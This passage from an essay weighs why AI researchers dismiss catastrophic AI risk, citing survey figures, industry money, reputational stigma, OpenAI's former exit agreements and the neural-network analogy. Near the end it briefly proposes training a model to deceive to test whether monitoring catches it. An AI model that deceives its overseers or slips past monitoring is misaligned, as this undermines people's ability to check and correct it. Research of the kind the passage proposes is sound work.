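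Still, researchers' ignorance matters when an outsider judges AI risk by how many experts dismiss it. If an AI researcher has never encountered the arguments for the risk, their dismissal is little evidence against those arguments, just as support from doctors who had not studied the trials on dietary fat was little evidence for low-fat diets.

### Money and the cost of speaking up

Companies and investors stand to gain if people believe AI is safe. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation. In Field's survey, people working in industry agreed most strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. But the published averages imply only about 14 industry respondents, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The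 industry respondents also disagreed more than any other group with the claim that safety work wastes time.

The risk to a researcher's reputation from raising the subject has changed over time. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A young researcher who heard that would have had reason to pick another topic. Yet when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing extinction. A reputational cascade would produce this kind of gap between public ridicule and survey answers, but the gap doesn't prove there was one, because a researcher could consistently think the danger is both real and very distant.

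OpenAI's exit agreements are better evidence. Until May 2024, the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he believed this would cost his family most of its wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them. The agreements silenced people who knew a lot about the technology, and outsiders had no way to tell how many.

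Raising AI risk now carries less stigma. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Prominent sceptics don't seem to be suffering for their views either, and they have debated their critics. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims and links to three debates between members of the two groups.

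### How far the neural-network comparison goes

People who worry about AI sometimes compare themselves with the few who kept working on neural networks. The comparison partly holds, because for years hardly anyone in machine learning studied AI catastrophe, and a few private donors supported the work, much as a small Canadian programme supported Hinton. With so few people looking, the lack of findings was only weak evidence against the risk.

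That shortage has eased, and sceptics can now claim to be the newcomers. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the AI safety camp as well established, and say that sceptics came together only in 2024, during a fight over a Californian safety bill. They also agree that the AI field herded when it sidelined neural networks, but they infer from this that researchers may now be herding around the transformer, which would make progress slower than the number of papers suggests.

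The comparison best fits the first dismissal, that neural networks would soon hit a wall. People who said this were repeating an old mistake about the same technology, and results proved them wrong, just as the 2012 image contest had proved earlier skeptics wrong.

No such contest is available to test the dismissal of AI risk. Supporters of neural networks needed only one clear success, and a failed entry harmed nobody. A catastrophe would refute the sceptics of AI risk, but too late to help, and a year without one does little to confirm their view. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will prove catastrophic and that, even if it will, there was only a 1% chance of a catastrophe with the systems built so far. Since none has happened, they should lower their 10% estimate to about 9.9%.

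Researchers can test parts of the sceptics' case. They can train a model to deceive and see whether monitoring catches it, or measure how quickly hospitals and power companies give AI control over important decisions. The tournament's next large batch of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. The answer will again show which group was right about the speed of AI progress, but not whether AGI is dangerous.
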